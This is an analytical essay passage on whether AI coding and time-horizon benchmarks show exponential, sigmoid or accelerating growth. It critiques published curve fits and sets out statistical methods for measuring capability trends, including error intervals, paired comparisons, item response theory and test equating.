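Before the correction, the Gompertz curve is about three times as likely as the line, which is weak evidence. After it, the line is 7 times as likely as the Gompertz curve, or 77 times with the stricter way of counting parameters. Krakauer's strongest case for an S-curve is GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, where the logistic curve beats the line by 12.9 points of AIC. But GPQA Diamond has only eight data points, and after the correction the logistic curve beats the line under one way of counting parameters and loses under the other.

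The Gompertz curve also has an impossible ceiling of 104%. Krakauer takes this to mean that HumanEval had not yet saturated, but he used one of the fit's four parameters to estimate a ceiling already known to be 100%. He also didn't include an exponential among the curves he compared.

The OpenAI scores in the HumanEval series can easily fill both gaps. Nine of them set a record and come from models with a known release month, from Codex in July 2021 to o4-mini in April 2025. The results below come from fitting three two-parameter curves to those nine scores. The logistic curve has a fixed floor of 0% and ceiling of 100%.

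| Curve | Typical error | AIC above the best |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic from 0% to 100% | 2 points | 0 |
| Straight line | 4 points | 13 |
| Exponential | 7 points | 23 |

The small-sample correction makes no difference here, because all three curves have the same number of parameters. The logistic curve is about 500 times as likely as the line, which had passed 105% by April 2025. The factor of 500 overstates the evidence, because AIC assumes independent errors and these scores come from several test setups. But the exponential fits the score so badly that better data would be unlikely to change that.

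On this logistic curve, the odds double about every seven and a half months, and the curve bends only because the score can't exceed 100%. So the fit rules out exponential growth in the score but not in the odds.

### A sigmoid for METR's time horizons

A time horizon has no such limit, so if it levelled off, that would be a real slowdown. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that this may be about to happen. They took 15 record-setting models from METR's data, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max (November 2025), and fitted

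horizon = γ · σ(δ₁ · date + δ₂),

where σ is the logistic function and γ is the ceiling. METR had said that a sigmoid fit put the inflection point far in the future. The new fit put it on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper came out.

The fit's average squared error is much smaller than that of METR's exponential, 27 against 340. If the horizons are in minutes, as the size of the errors suggests, the typical misses are about 5 and 18 minutes. But squared error in minutes depends almost entirely on the newest models. METR's original estimates were 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 and 173 minutes for GPT-5.1 Codex Max. A curve that gives GPT-4 a horizon of zero adds 29 to the sum of squared errors, while a 10% miss on GPT-5.1 Codex Max adds 299. A sigmoid with a midpoint in June 2025 that runs close to the 2025 horizons would give GPT-4 a horizon of under 15 seconds, but that error would add very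 little to the sum.

METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the horizon, so a tenfold error counts the same for an old model as for a new one. This is the natural choice for testing exponential growth, which is a claim about ratios. Someone who only wants to forecast the next model might reasonably give recent models more weight, but then five models from 2025 largely determine the S-curve's ceiling and midpoint.

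Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison isn't fair, because they fitted the curves by different criteria. For example, a more flexible exponential, with separate terms for base skill and reasoning, has an error of 2,875. It includes the ordinary exponential as a special case, so if they had fitted it to minimise this error, it would have matched or beaten the ordinary exponential's 340. Instead, they fitted it to maximise the likelihood of the AI models' successes and failures on individual tasks.

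METR addresses the general question on its results page, without mentioning the paper. It found that an exponential fits the data for models up to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic curve. It calls a logistic curve a poor fit because it has seen no sign of slowing growth, and it warns that tiny changes in early data can produce "wildly different asymptotes". The warning is correct, as the example with ceilings of 100 and 1,000 shows, and it means that METR's data can't rule out a ceiling well above the current horizons.

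### Base skill multiplied by reasoning

Ge and colleagues also offer a reason to expect a slowdown. They model the horizon as

horizon = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning),

where base skill and reasoning each follow their own sigmoid, and the reasoning term is zero for models that don't reason before answering. On this account, larger models and more data drove progress until that became too expensive, and reasoning then took over. The fit puts the inflection point for base skill in November 2024 and for reasoning in June 2026.

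Their theorem covers a simplified version, in which k technologies multiply together and mature at equal intervals:

f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα), with α at least 2.

Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the technologies' proportional growth rates add up. The growth rate of each σ(x − iα) is 1 − σ(x − iα), which is close to 1 before the technology matures and close to 0 afterwards. With three technologies, the total growth rate starts near 3 and falls through 2 and 1 to 0. By the theorem, f grows in proportion to e^(kx) before time 0, is roughly e^(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²) while the technologies are maturing, and stays between 1/4 and 1 after the last one matures at kα.

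This explains how several technologies with limits can together produce a long, nearly exponential rise. It also predicts that doublings will take longer as each technology matures, but METR's doubling time was 196 days for the period since 2019 and only 89 days for the period since 2024. The fitted model can reproduce a speed-up because its reasoning term switches on only with o1. The theorem doesn't cover that case because it assumes that all the technologies grow from the start.

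The slowdown also depends on no new technologies arriving. If they keep arriving, each adds its own growth, and total growth need not slow. Ge and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open whether another advance as large as reasoning will come. *Position*, the version for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, has a firmer title, which states that AI capabilities are not increasing exponentially. Its abstract still describes the goal as showing how fragile the exponential forecasts are, and also calls for better ways to evaluate them.

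### What happened next

Ge and colleagues ask readers to judge the competing models by later data. Their simple sigmoid implies a ceiling of about 206 minutes, or 3.4 hours, on METR's original tasks. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, which is 6 June 2025 in their fit. o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and Grok 4 had 109 in July, and a straight line between them gives 103 minutes on 6 June.

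One model, Claude Opus 4.5, had already passed it. METR added the model in December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the paper, with a horizon of 289 minutes on the same tasks. The estimate's 95% interval started at 110 minutes, so that result alone couldn't refute the sigmoid.

The next table compares the ceiling with METR's three doubling times from January 2026, one each for trends starting in 2019, 2023 and 2024. Each exponential starts from GPT-5's horizon of 214 minutes in August 2025, measured on the extended tasks. The only figure for September comes from a news report, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information for the claim that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week.

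| Forecast | February 2026 (Claude Opus 4.6) | September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra) |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | At most 3.4 hours | At most 3.4 hours |
| Doubling every 196 days | 6.8 hours | 14 hours |
| Doubling every 131 days | 9.3 hours | 29 hours |
| Doubling every 89 days | 15 hours | 76 hours |
| Result | About 12 hours | About a work week |

The change of tasks makes the sigmoid look somewhat worse than it was. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% when METR extended its task set, and raising the sigmoid's ceiling by the same amount gives 5.3 hours. That is the lower end of METR's interval for Opus 4.6, so the February result was strong but not conclusive evidence against the sigmoid. A horizon of a work week is more than seven times the adjusted ceiling. METR used longer tasks for that measurement, but they are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

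The model with separate base and reasoning terms is harder to test because its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026. The forecast then falls below METR's line, and GPT-6 Astra appears to be well above it.

METR's long-run trend was also a poor forecast. At one doubling every 196 days, the September horizon would have been 14 hours, roughly a third of the reported figure. The results fall between the forecasts based on the two faster rates. According to Faisal, METR's November update puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

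The essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, puts the Wharton School team's forecast first in a list of cases where people declared an S-curve too early. Solar power is second. Forecasters kept expecting installations to level off, but installations kept growing every year. The essay accepts that every exponential must end, but it objects to assuming, without a model of what would cause the end, that it comes at the moment of the analysis.

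But the failure of a sigmoid with a ceiling of a few hours is not evidence for or against one with a ceiling of a few thousand hours. Aircraft speed records, another of the essay's examples, rose through several engine technologies, each with its own limit, until nobody had enough reason to build anything faster. A forecaster who looked only at the speeds could not have known which technology would be the last.

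### Has growth become faster than exponential?

Several analyses find that progress has sped up. The most careful comparison is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which tested eight curves on four measures of ability. It fitted each curve to the data up to a certain date, used it to predict the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated. This tests each curve on data that wasn't used to fit it, which neither Krakauer nor Ge and colleagues did.

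Three of the measures sped up: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's horizon, and a combined mathematics score. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, forecast these measures best. The line for reasoning models starts higher and rises two to three times as fast. A straight line on a logarithmic scale is an exponential, so for METR's horizon this means one exponential followed by a steeper one. Several curves with continuous acceleration, rather than a single change in rate, also forecast well, and Epoch AI couldn't determine the exact growth rate.

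The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, is the closest to one-shot coding. Models write machine-learning programs without outside tools and get only five attempts to submit working code. A single straight line fitted the results best, with no sign of a speed-up. Epoch AI suggests this is because developers haven't aimed their recent training at such restricted settings, but the data also included only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect. If the result holds, the acceleration in METR's horizons may be due in large part to models using tools and repeated attempts, so it would be risky to assume the same acceleration for programs written in one go.

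The LessWrong post *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fitted four trends to METR's results on individual tasks. In one, ability rises in a straight line, which means the horizon grows exponentially. In two others ability can accelerate, and in the last, an S-curve, it levels off. All four fitted about equally well, but their forecasts differed widely. The straight line reaches a one-month horizon around September 2028 and an accelerating quadratic curve around November 2027, while the S-curve almost never reaches it. The post also tried a curve that goes to infinity on a particular date. The data hardly changed the estimate of that date from the initial assumption, so they contained almost no information about it.

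A METR researcher replied that the fits used only recent models and that some of the curves probably wouldn't fit the data back to 2019. The author added the older models, and the four trends still scored about the same, although none fit the change of pace in 2024 well. The score measures how well a trend predicts results left out of the fit. Most of those results lie in the middle of the data, where all four trends agree, so similar scores don't mean the trends would forecast equally well.

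There is also a theoretical argument for growth that eventually outpaces any exponential. If an AI could do everything people can, no task would be too long for it, and its horizon would be infinite. An exponential never reaches infinity, so growth would have to speed up at some point. In a METR post (2026), one of the original paper's main authors calls this a good argument but says there is little data on how the acceleration would go. In one well-known forecasting model, changing only the assumption about this acceleration moves the predicted arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

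Some of the measured speed-up may come from the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly harder for AI. On METR's extended tasks, the horizon rose from about 5 minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024 to 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, mostly within that stretch. The flat stretch can't explain the following year, when the horizon rose from one hour to about 12, doubling roughly every 100 days. The weak point in that year's data is that the human times for most of the longer tasks are only estimates. Tom Cunningham of METR has pointed out that a consistent error in these times would distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

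The latest claim of a speed-up covers only Anthropic's models. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR based the 1.9-fold estimate on a benchmark index of those models. METR had no decisive evidence but thought AI had probably caused much of the gain. It also gave the broader estimate a wide margin of uncertainty.

### Records, start dates and small samples

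Most of these trends use only record-setting models, and a record can rise even when nothing improves. Suppose every new model has a true score of 85%, but luck varies the measured scores with a standard deviation of 3 points. After ten models, the best score so far would be about 90% on average, and after forty it would be between 91% and 92%. The record climbs quickly and then levels off, like the top of an S-curve, although ability hasn't changed. If developers start releasing models more often, luck raises the record faster, which can look like acceleration.

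Records also violate AIC's assumption that errors are independent. A lucky score remains the record until another model beats it, so one overestimate can affect the series for months. To address these problems, Epoch AI repeated its analysis with four versions of the data, including one based on the main numbered releases of three companies and one that filled in the days between records. It found the same speed-up each time, so the selection of models probably didn't cause it.

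METR's data are harder to check this way. When METR extended its task set, it remeasured only 14 of 33 models, partly because the others had been far behind the best models when they came out. Eleven of the 14 were record-setters. Being selective is sensible when each measurement takes a week or two, but it leaves few ordinary releases to compare with the record-setters.

With so few points, simpler curves often forecast better than flexible ones. METR (2026) found this when fitting success rates against task length, the step before fitting the trend over time. It left out one group of related tasks at a time and predicted their results from the rest. Of about a dozen methods, a logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted best, although METR's standard method estimates a separate slope for each. The trend over time has far fewer data points, one per model, which makes a bend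 or a ceiling even harder to estimate.

Reanalyses can also make an exponential look better established than it is. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, counting people's failed attempts raised METR's horizons by 28% to 47% but barely changed the doubling time. That stability is good evidence about the rate if growth is exponential, but it can't show that growth is exponential, because calculating a doubling time already assumes it is.

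Even a forecast that uses no curve depends on when the trend began. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* suggests that, if you know nothing about a trend's causes, you should expect it to continue for about as long as it has already lasted. The AI trend was seven years old in 2026 if counted from 2019, and under the essay's assumptions it had a 22% chance of ending within two years (1 − 7/9). But if the current trend began with o1-preview in September 2024, it was about 20 months old when the essay appeared in May 2026, and the same rule gives a 55% chance.

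## How should the growth be measured?

Many of the disputes about the curve persist because nobody has given every model generation since GPT-3 the same new problems under the same conditions. Running the models would not cost much. Santos de Moura and colleagues budgeted $600 to query eight commercial models, each of which wrote 11,900 programs. It would be harder to write the problems, time people on them and find substitutes for models that no longer exist.

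### Decide what should grow before running anything

The evaluator should first write down which quantity is expected to grow exponentially, because almost any rising series can be made exponential by choosing the scale afterwards. The odds of solving a problem of fixed difficulty and the time horizon are both suitable quantities for one-shot code.

Release date is the only practical measure to plot growth against, because many models have no public estimate of training compute. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) audited the public record on 62 AI systems and found that only seven had both a compute estimate and a METR time horizon. Of the 27 closed models, 19 had no compute estimate.

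The plan should also specify which models to include and which curves to compare. Including each developer's main releases is safer than including only record-setting models, because a model can set a record by luck.

### Write new problems and time people on them

The problems should be newer than the training data of the newest model in the comparison. They will then be new to all the older models too, so the same set can be used to test every generation without contamination distorting the trend.

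The test problems should vary widely in difficulty, from ones that take a skilled programmer about a minute to ones that take many hours. A problem provides little information about a model that always or never solves it. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) gives a formula for the information that a problem provides about a model's ability. In the formula's simplest form, the information is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of solving the problem. This product is 0.25 when p is 50% and 0.0475 when p is 95%, so it takes about five problems that the model has a 95% chance of solving to provide as much information as one that it has a 50% chance of solving.

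Evaluators shouldn't favor problems that current models fail. Kwa and colleagues point out that many benchmarks do this, which biases any comparison with people.

Human completion times depend heavily on who does the work. In METR's test on its own software issues, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix them as the code's maintainers. Using self-contained problems should reduce this gap. Assigning problems to programmers at random would keep the strongest programmers from getting all the hard ones.

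The problems should also come from many independent sources. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) repeatedly drew sets of 100 school mathematics problems. When each problem came from a different template, one model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points between draws. When each set contained ten variants of each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. A score on 100 coding problems adapted from a few standard exercises would probably also depend heavily on which exercises were chosen.

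### Run every generation in one harness

Every model should be evaluated with the same problems, tests and rules for extracting code. Base models and chat models need slightly different prompts, but the evaluator can write both versions in advance and use separate practice problems to choose between them for each model.

Some settings will still differ between models. Santos de Moura and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random the output is, to 0.8 for every model they ran except GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, whose interface accepts only 1. The evaluator should publish such exceptions.

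Evaluators should run each model at several fixed limits, such as 2,000, 8,000 and 32,000 tokens per answer, and again at its highest reasoning effort, to separate gains from better models from gains from longer reasoning. Draft guidance from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation lists cost control among its principles because more reasoning effort can inflate scores, according to the news site Executive Gov. A model that hits the limit before submitting a program fails the problem, so evaluators should use the effort setting that best fits each limit.

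### The error in a single score

If a model solves a share p of n problems, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

The standard error of a 95% score on HumanEval's 164 problems is √(0.95 × 0.05/164), or 1.7 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, or about 3.3 points.

But *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that intervals based on this formula are usually much too narrow when a test has fewer than a few hundred problems. For a model that solves all 164 problems, the formula gives a standard error of zero, while the Wilson interval, a standard alternative, runs from 97.7% to 100%. For a model that solves 156 problems (95.1%), the Wilson interval runs from 90.7% to 97.5%. In odds, that is a range from about 10 to 39, or two doublings.

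Scores also change from run to run. In *Toward Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Yang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) repeated HumanEval with five open models of modest size. Under fixed settings, the scores had standard deviations of 1.4 to 2.6 points. They describe each score as an average of ten runs, but averages of ten independent runs on 164 problems couldn't have a standard deviation above about 1.2 points. Either these are single-run figures, or something besides sampling luck changed between runs. Hardware may have contributed, since the standard deviation for Qwen3-14B was 2.1 points on one type of graphics processor and 2.75 on a mixture. In either case, a published gain of two points between model generations could come from a lucky run.

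Setting the temperature to zero does not eliminate random variation in scores. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, still found standard deviations above 1.5 points at temperature zero, though they tested agentic coding, where small differences can build up over many steps. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against it for another reason. A problem that the model would solve 60% of the time may become one that it always solves. The score then depends more on which problems were chosen, and repeated runs can't average out that variation.

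### More attempts or more problems?

Taking several samples per problem reduces the random error from sampling, but not the random error from which problems are on the test. In an example by Miller, where the problems' success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, unlimited samples per problem would remove two-thirds of the variance in the score.

Repeated runs help less with real coding results. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026), 16 models each wrote five programs for each of 99 recent LeetCode problems, under each of two prompts. On average, a model's five programs all passed or all failed on about 80% of the problems, so there was little variation between runs to average out. Even unlimited repeats would narrow the interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. These figures are for a temperature of 0.3, and repeats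 would probably help more at higher temperatures or with more problems of middling difficulty.

Zhou and colleagues recommend doing two or three runs to measure how much of the variation is due to sampling luck, then spending the rest of the budget on more problems. By their cost formula, further runs become worthwhile when adding a problem costs more than generating about 3.5 programs. Fresh problems with measured human times cost far more than that, so five or ten samples per problem are reasonable, but they can't make up for having too few problems.

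Treating repeated attempts as new problems is also a mistake. If Zhou and colleagues had counted each model's 495 results under one prompt as independent, the interval for new problems of the same kind would have been half as wide as it should be. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models in their ranking were too close to tell apart.

The right uncertainty interval depends on the claim. According to Executive Gov, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. A claim about one-shot coding in general concerns the wider population, so its interval must account for the choice of problems.

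### Separating 97% from 98%

If two models take separate tests of n problems each, the variance of the difference between their scores is

(0.97 × 0.03 + 0.98 × 0.02)/n = 0.0487/n.

A benchmark needs about 1,900 problems for a true difference of one point to equal 1.96 standard errors, which is more than HumanEval and LiveCodeBench have together. Even with that many, the measured difference would fall short of significance about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 3,800 problems, according to Miller's sample-size formula, which replaces 1.96 with 1.96 + 0.84.

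Scoring both models on the same problems lowers these numbers, because a set that happens to be easy helps both. Suppose that out of 2,000 problems, the weaker model fails 60, the stronger fails 40, and both fail 25. Only the 35 problems that just the weaker model fails and the 15 that just the stronger fails affect the comparison. The variance per problem is then 50/2,000 − 0.01² = 0.0249, about half of 0.0487.

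Pairing removes only the luck of the problem set, so sampling luck makes up a larger share of the remaining variance and repeats become more useful. The last row of the table assumes that sampling luck is a quarter of each model's variance, close to the median that Zhou and colleagues found. That fraction may differ for scores this close to 100%.

| Design | Problems for a 50% chance of detecting the difference | Problems for an 80% chance |
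|---|---|---|
| Separate problems, one program each | 1,900 | 3,800 |
| Same problems, one program each | 960 | 1,950 |
| Same problems, five programs each | 570 | 1,170 |

Using harder problems reduces the number needed even more. A model that solves 98% of problems has about 1.5 times the odds of solving one as a model that solves 97%. If the same ratio holds on problems that the weaker model solves half the time, the stronger one solves about 60% of them. An 80% chance of detecting the difference between 50% and 60% requires only about 370 problems per model, even if the models attempt separate sets.

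Evaluators can make such comparisons with *evalci* (2026), a Python library that computes paired intervals from the output of common harnesses and can account for problems that come in related groups.

### Put models and problems on one scale

Item response theory is a statistical method that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each model an ability θ and each problem a difficulty b, and assumes that

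p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)).

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses this formula with an added slope α, and applies it to whole benchmarks instead of single problems. If θ rises by the same amount each year, the odds again grow exponentially.

More complex versions of the Rasch model let the odds of success rise faster with ability on some problems than on others. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) warns that two models with equal accuracy can then get different ability estimates. In the Rasch model, two models that solve the same number of problems from the same set always get the same estimate, which makes the trend easier to check. But problems with broken tests violate its assumptions, so the evaluator should look for problems that even the strongest models fail unexpectedly often.

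*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* points out that the estimated difficulties also depend on which models took the test, and Costa notes that they can be unstable when the models are few or very similar. The time humans take on each task provides an independent check. If the difficulty b rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, without a flat stretch like the one in METR's data, the slope can be used to convert ability into a time horizon.

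### Join old and new tests

Models will eventually solve every problem in the test, and the evaluator will need harder ones. To compare scores on the new problems with scores on the old ones, the evaluator can use test equating, the method exam boards use to make marks comparable from year to year. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) explains that two tests can be linked by questions that appear in both or by test-takers who take both.

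Suppose 30 problems appear in both an old and a new test. Their average difficulty is 0.4 on the old scale and −1.6 on the new one, whose zero is set by a harder collection of problems. Adding 2.0 to every ability and difficulty on the new scale puts the results on the old scale. If the spread of the shared problems' difficulties also differs between the two scales, the evaluator first has to rescale the new results to match.

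Shared problems are older, so they may leak into the training data of newer models. If they do, they look too easy next to the fresh problems, which makes the correction too large and growth look faster than it was. Keeping the shared problems secret can prevent this. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a US government programme, announced in July 2026, that tests models on data their developers can't see. The evaluator should also drop any shared problem whose difficulty has fallen much more than the others'.

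The stretching matters because it can change the measured growth rate. Costa compared the horizons of seven models on the original and extended versions of METR's tasks. One doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. Joining the two series directly would therefore make a steady doubling every six months appear to speed up to every five when the tasks changed. Seven models are too few to measure the stretch well. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% stretch would take 23 to 31 models tested on both versions, and recommends choosing them from across the range of scores.

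*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) proposes extending a test gradually instead of replacing it. A core set of problems fixes the scale. When that set becomes too easy for a model, the evaluator generates new problems near the limit of the model's ability and places them on the same scale.

### Find substitutes for retired models

Developers eventually switch off old models, and outsiders can no longer run them on new problems. Kwa and colleagues couldn't get the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so they tested davinci-002 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct instead, which OpenAI advertised as performing equally well, and plotted them at the originals' release dates. If a substitute is better than the model it replaces, the trend starts too high and growth looks too slow. An evaluator can check for this by running the substitute on HumanEval and comparing its score with the original's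 published score.

Open models from the same period are more dependable, since anyone who keeps a copy can run it indefinitely. GPT-J from 2021 and CodeGen from 2022 could serve as fixed reference points in every future test, and Costa recommends a permanent panel of such models. These models can help link results from different tests, but they were weaker than the best closed models and so can't represent the best performance of their time.

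For current models, the best precaution is to save every program they write. If evaluators later find faulty tests, they can rerun the saved programs on corrected tests, even if the model is no longer available to write new ones.

### Test the curves on later models

The evaluator should judge the competing curves by how well they forecast new results, as Epoch AI did, rather than by how closely they fit existing data, as Ge and colleagues did. The evaluator should fit each curve to the models released before a certain date, publish its forecast for the next models, and wait for their results. Each forecast should give the probability of passing each group of problems. Scoring the forecasts by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual results penalises a confident mistake more than a cautious one.

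### An invented example

The data in this example are invented. Five model generations, A to E, come out one year apart. Each writes one program for each of 300 new problems, of which 100 take skilled programmers about 10 minutes, 100 take 40 minutes and 100 take 160 minutes. The first three columns of results show how many programs passed.

| Generation | Year | 10 min | 40 min | 160 min | Overall score | Ability θ | Time horizon |
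|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 49 | 9 | 2 | 20.0% | −2.1 | 9 min |
| B | 1 | 71 | 30 | 4 | 35.0% | −1.0 | 20 min |
| C | 2 | 92 | 55 | 17 | 54.7% | 0.3 | 49 min |
| D | 3 | 95 | 79 | 30 | 68.0% | 1.2 | 92 min |
| E | 4 | 99 | 88 | 53 | 80.0% | 2.1 | 171 min |

A Rasch model with one difficulty, b, per group gives b = −2 for the 10-minute problems, 0 for the 40-minute ones and 2 for the 160-minute ones. Fitting the model sets the abilities and difficulties so that the predicted passes add up to the actual total for each generation and each group. For C, the model predicts 91, 57 and 15 passes, close to the actual 92, 55 and 17.

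A straight line fitted to the five abilities rises by 1.06 a year, with a standard error of 0.046 calculated from the scatter around the line. With five points and two fitted parameters, the 95% interval extends 3.18 standard errors either way, from 0.91 to 1.21. The odds of solving any given problem therefore double every 7.8 months (12 · ln 2 / 1.06), with a 95% interval of 6.9 to 9.1 months.

Each fourfold increase in human time lowers the log-odds by 2, so each doubling lowers them by 1. The time horizon therefore doubles every 12/1.06 = 11.3 months, with an interval from 9.9 to 13.1. Both doubling times are correct, but they describe different quantities. The odds calculated from the overall score double even more slowly, every 12 months, because that score averages over problems of very different difficulty.

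One way to test the curves is to fit them to the first four generations and compare their predictions for E, which passed 240 of 300. Exponential growth in the score itself predicts 337 passes, which is impossible. Exponential growth in the odds predicts about 250, and a straight line through the overall scores predicts 256. Sampling luck alone gives E's count a standard deviation of about 6, so one more generation can't settle which of the other two curves is better.

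The intervals are still too narrow, because they treat the group difficulties and the human times as exact. Kwa and colleagues include more of the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling families of related tasks, then tasks within them, then runs, and recalculating the trend each time. E's horizon is already longer than the longest problems, so measuring a sixth generation would require harder ones.

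### Questions to ask about a published claim

- Which quantity doubles, and did the researchers choose it before they saw the results?
- Does every score come from one program per problem, written without running code?
- Did all the models attempt the same problems in the same harness, with stated token limits?
- Are the problems newer than every model's training data, and has anyone counted the broken ones?
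- Do the models mostly score well above 0% and well below 100%?
- If the test changed along the way, how many problems or models link the two versions?
- Does the doubling time come with an interval that allows for the choice of problems?
- Has another group found a similar rate? In Costa's audit, 52 of the 71 quantitative results came from a single METR project.
- Did the exponential predict later models better than a straight line or an S-curve did?
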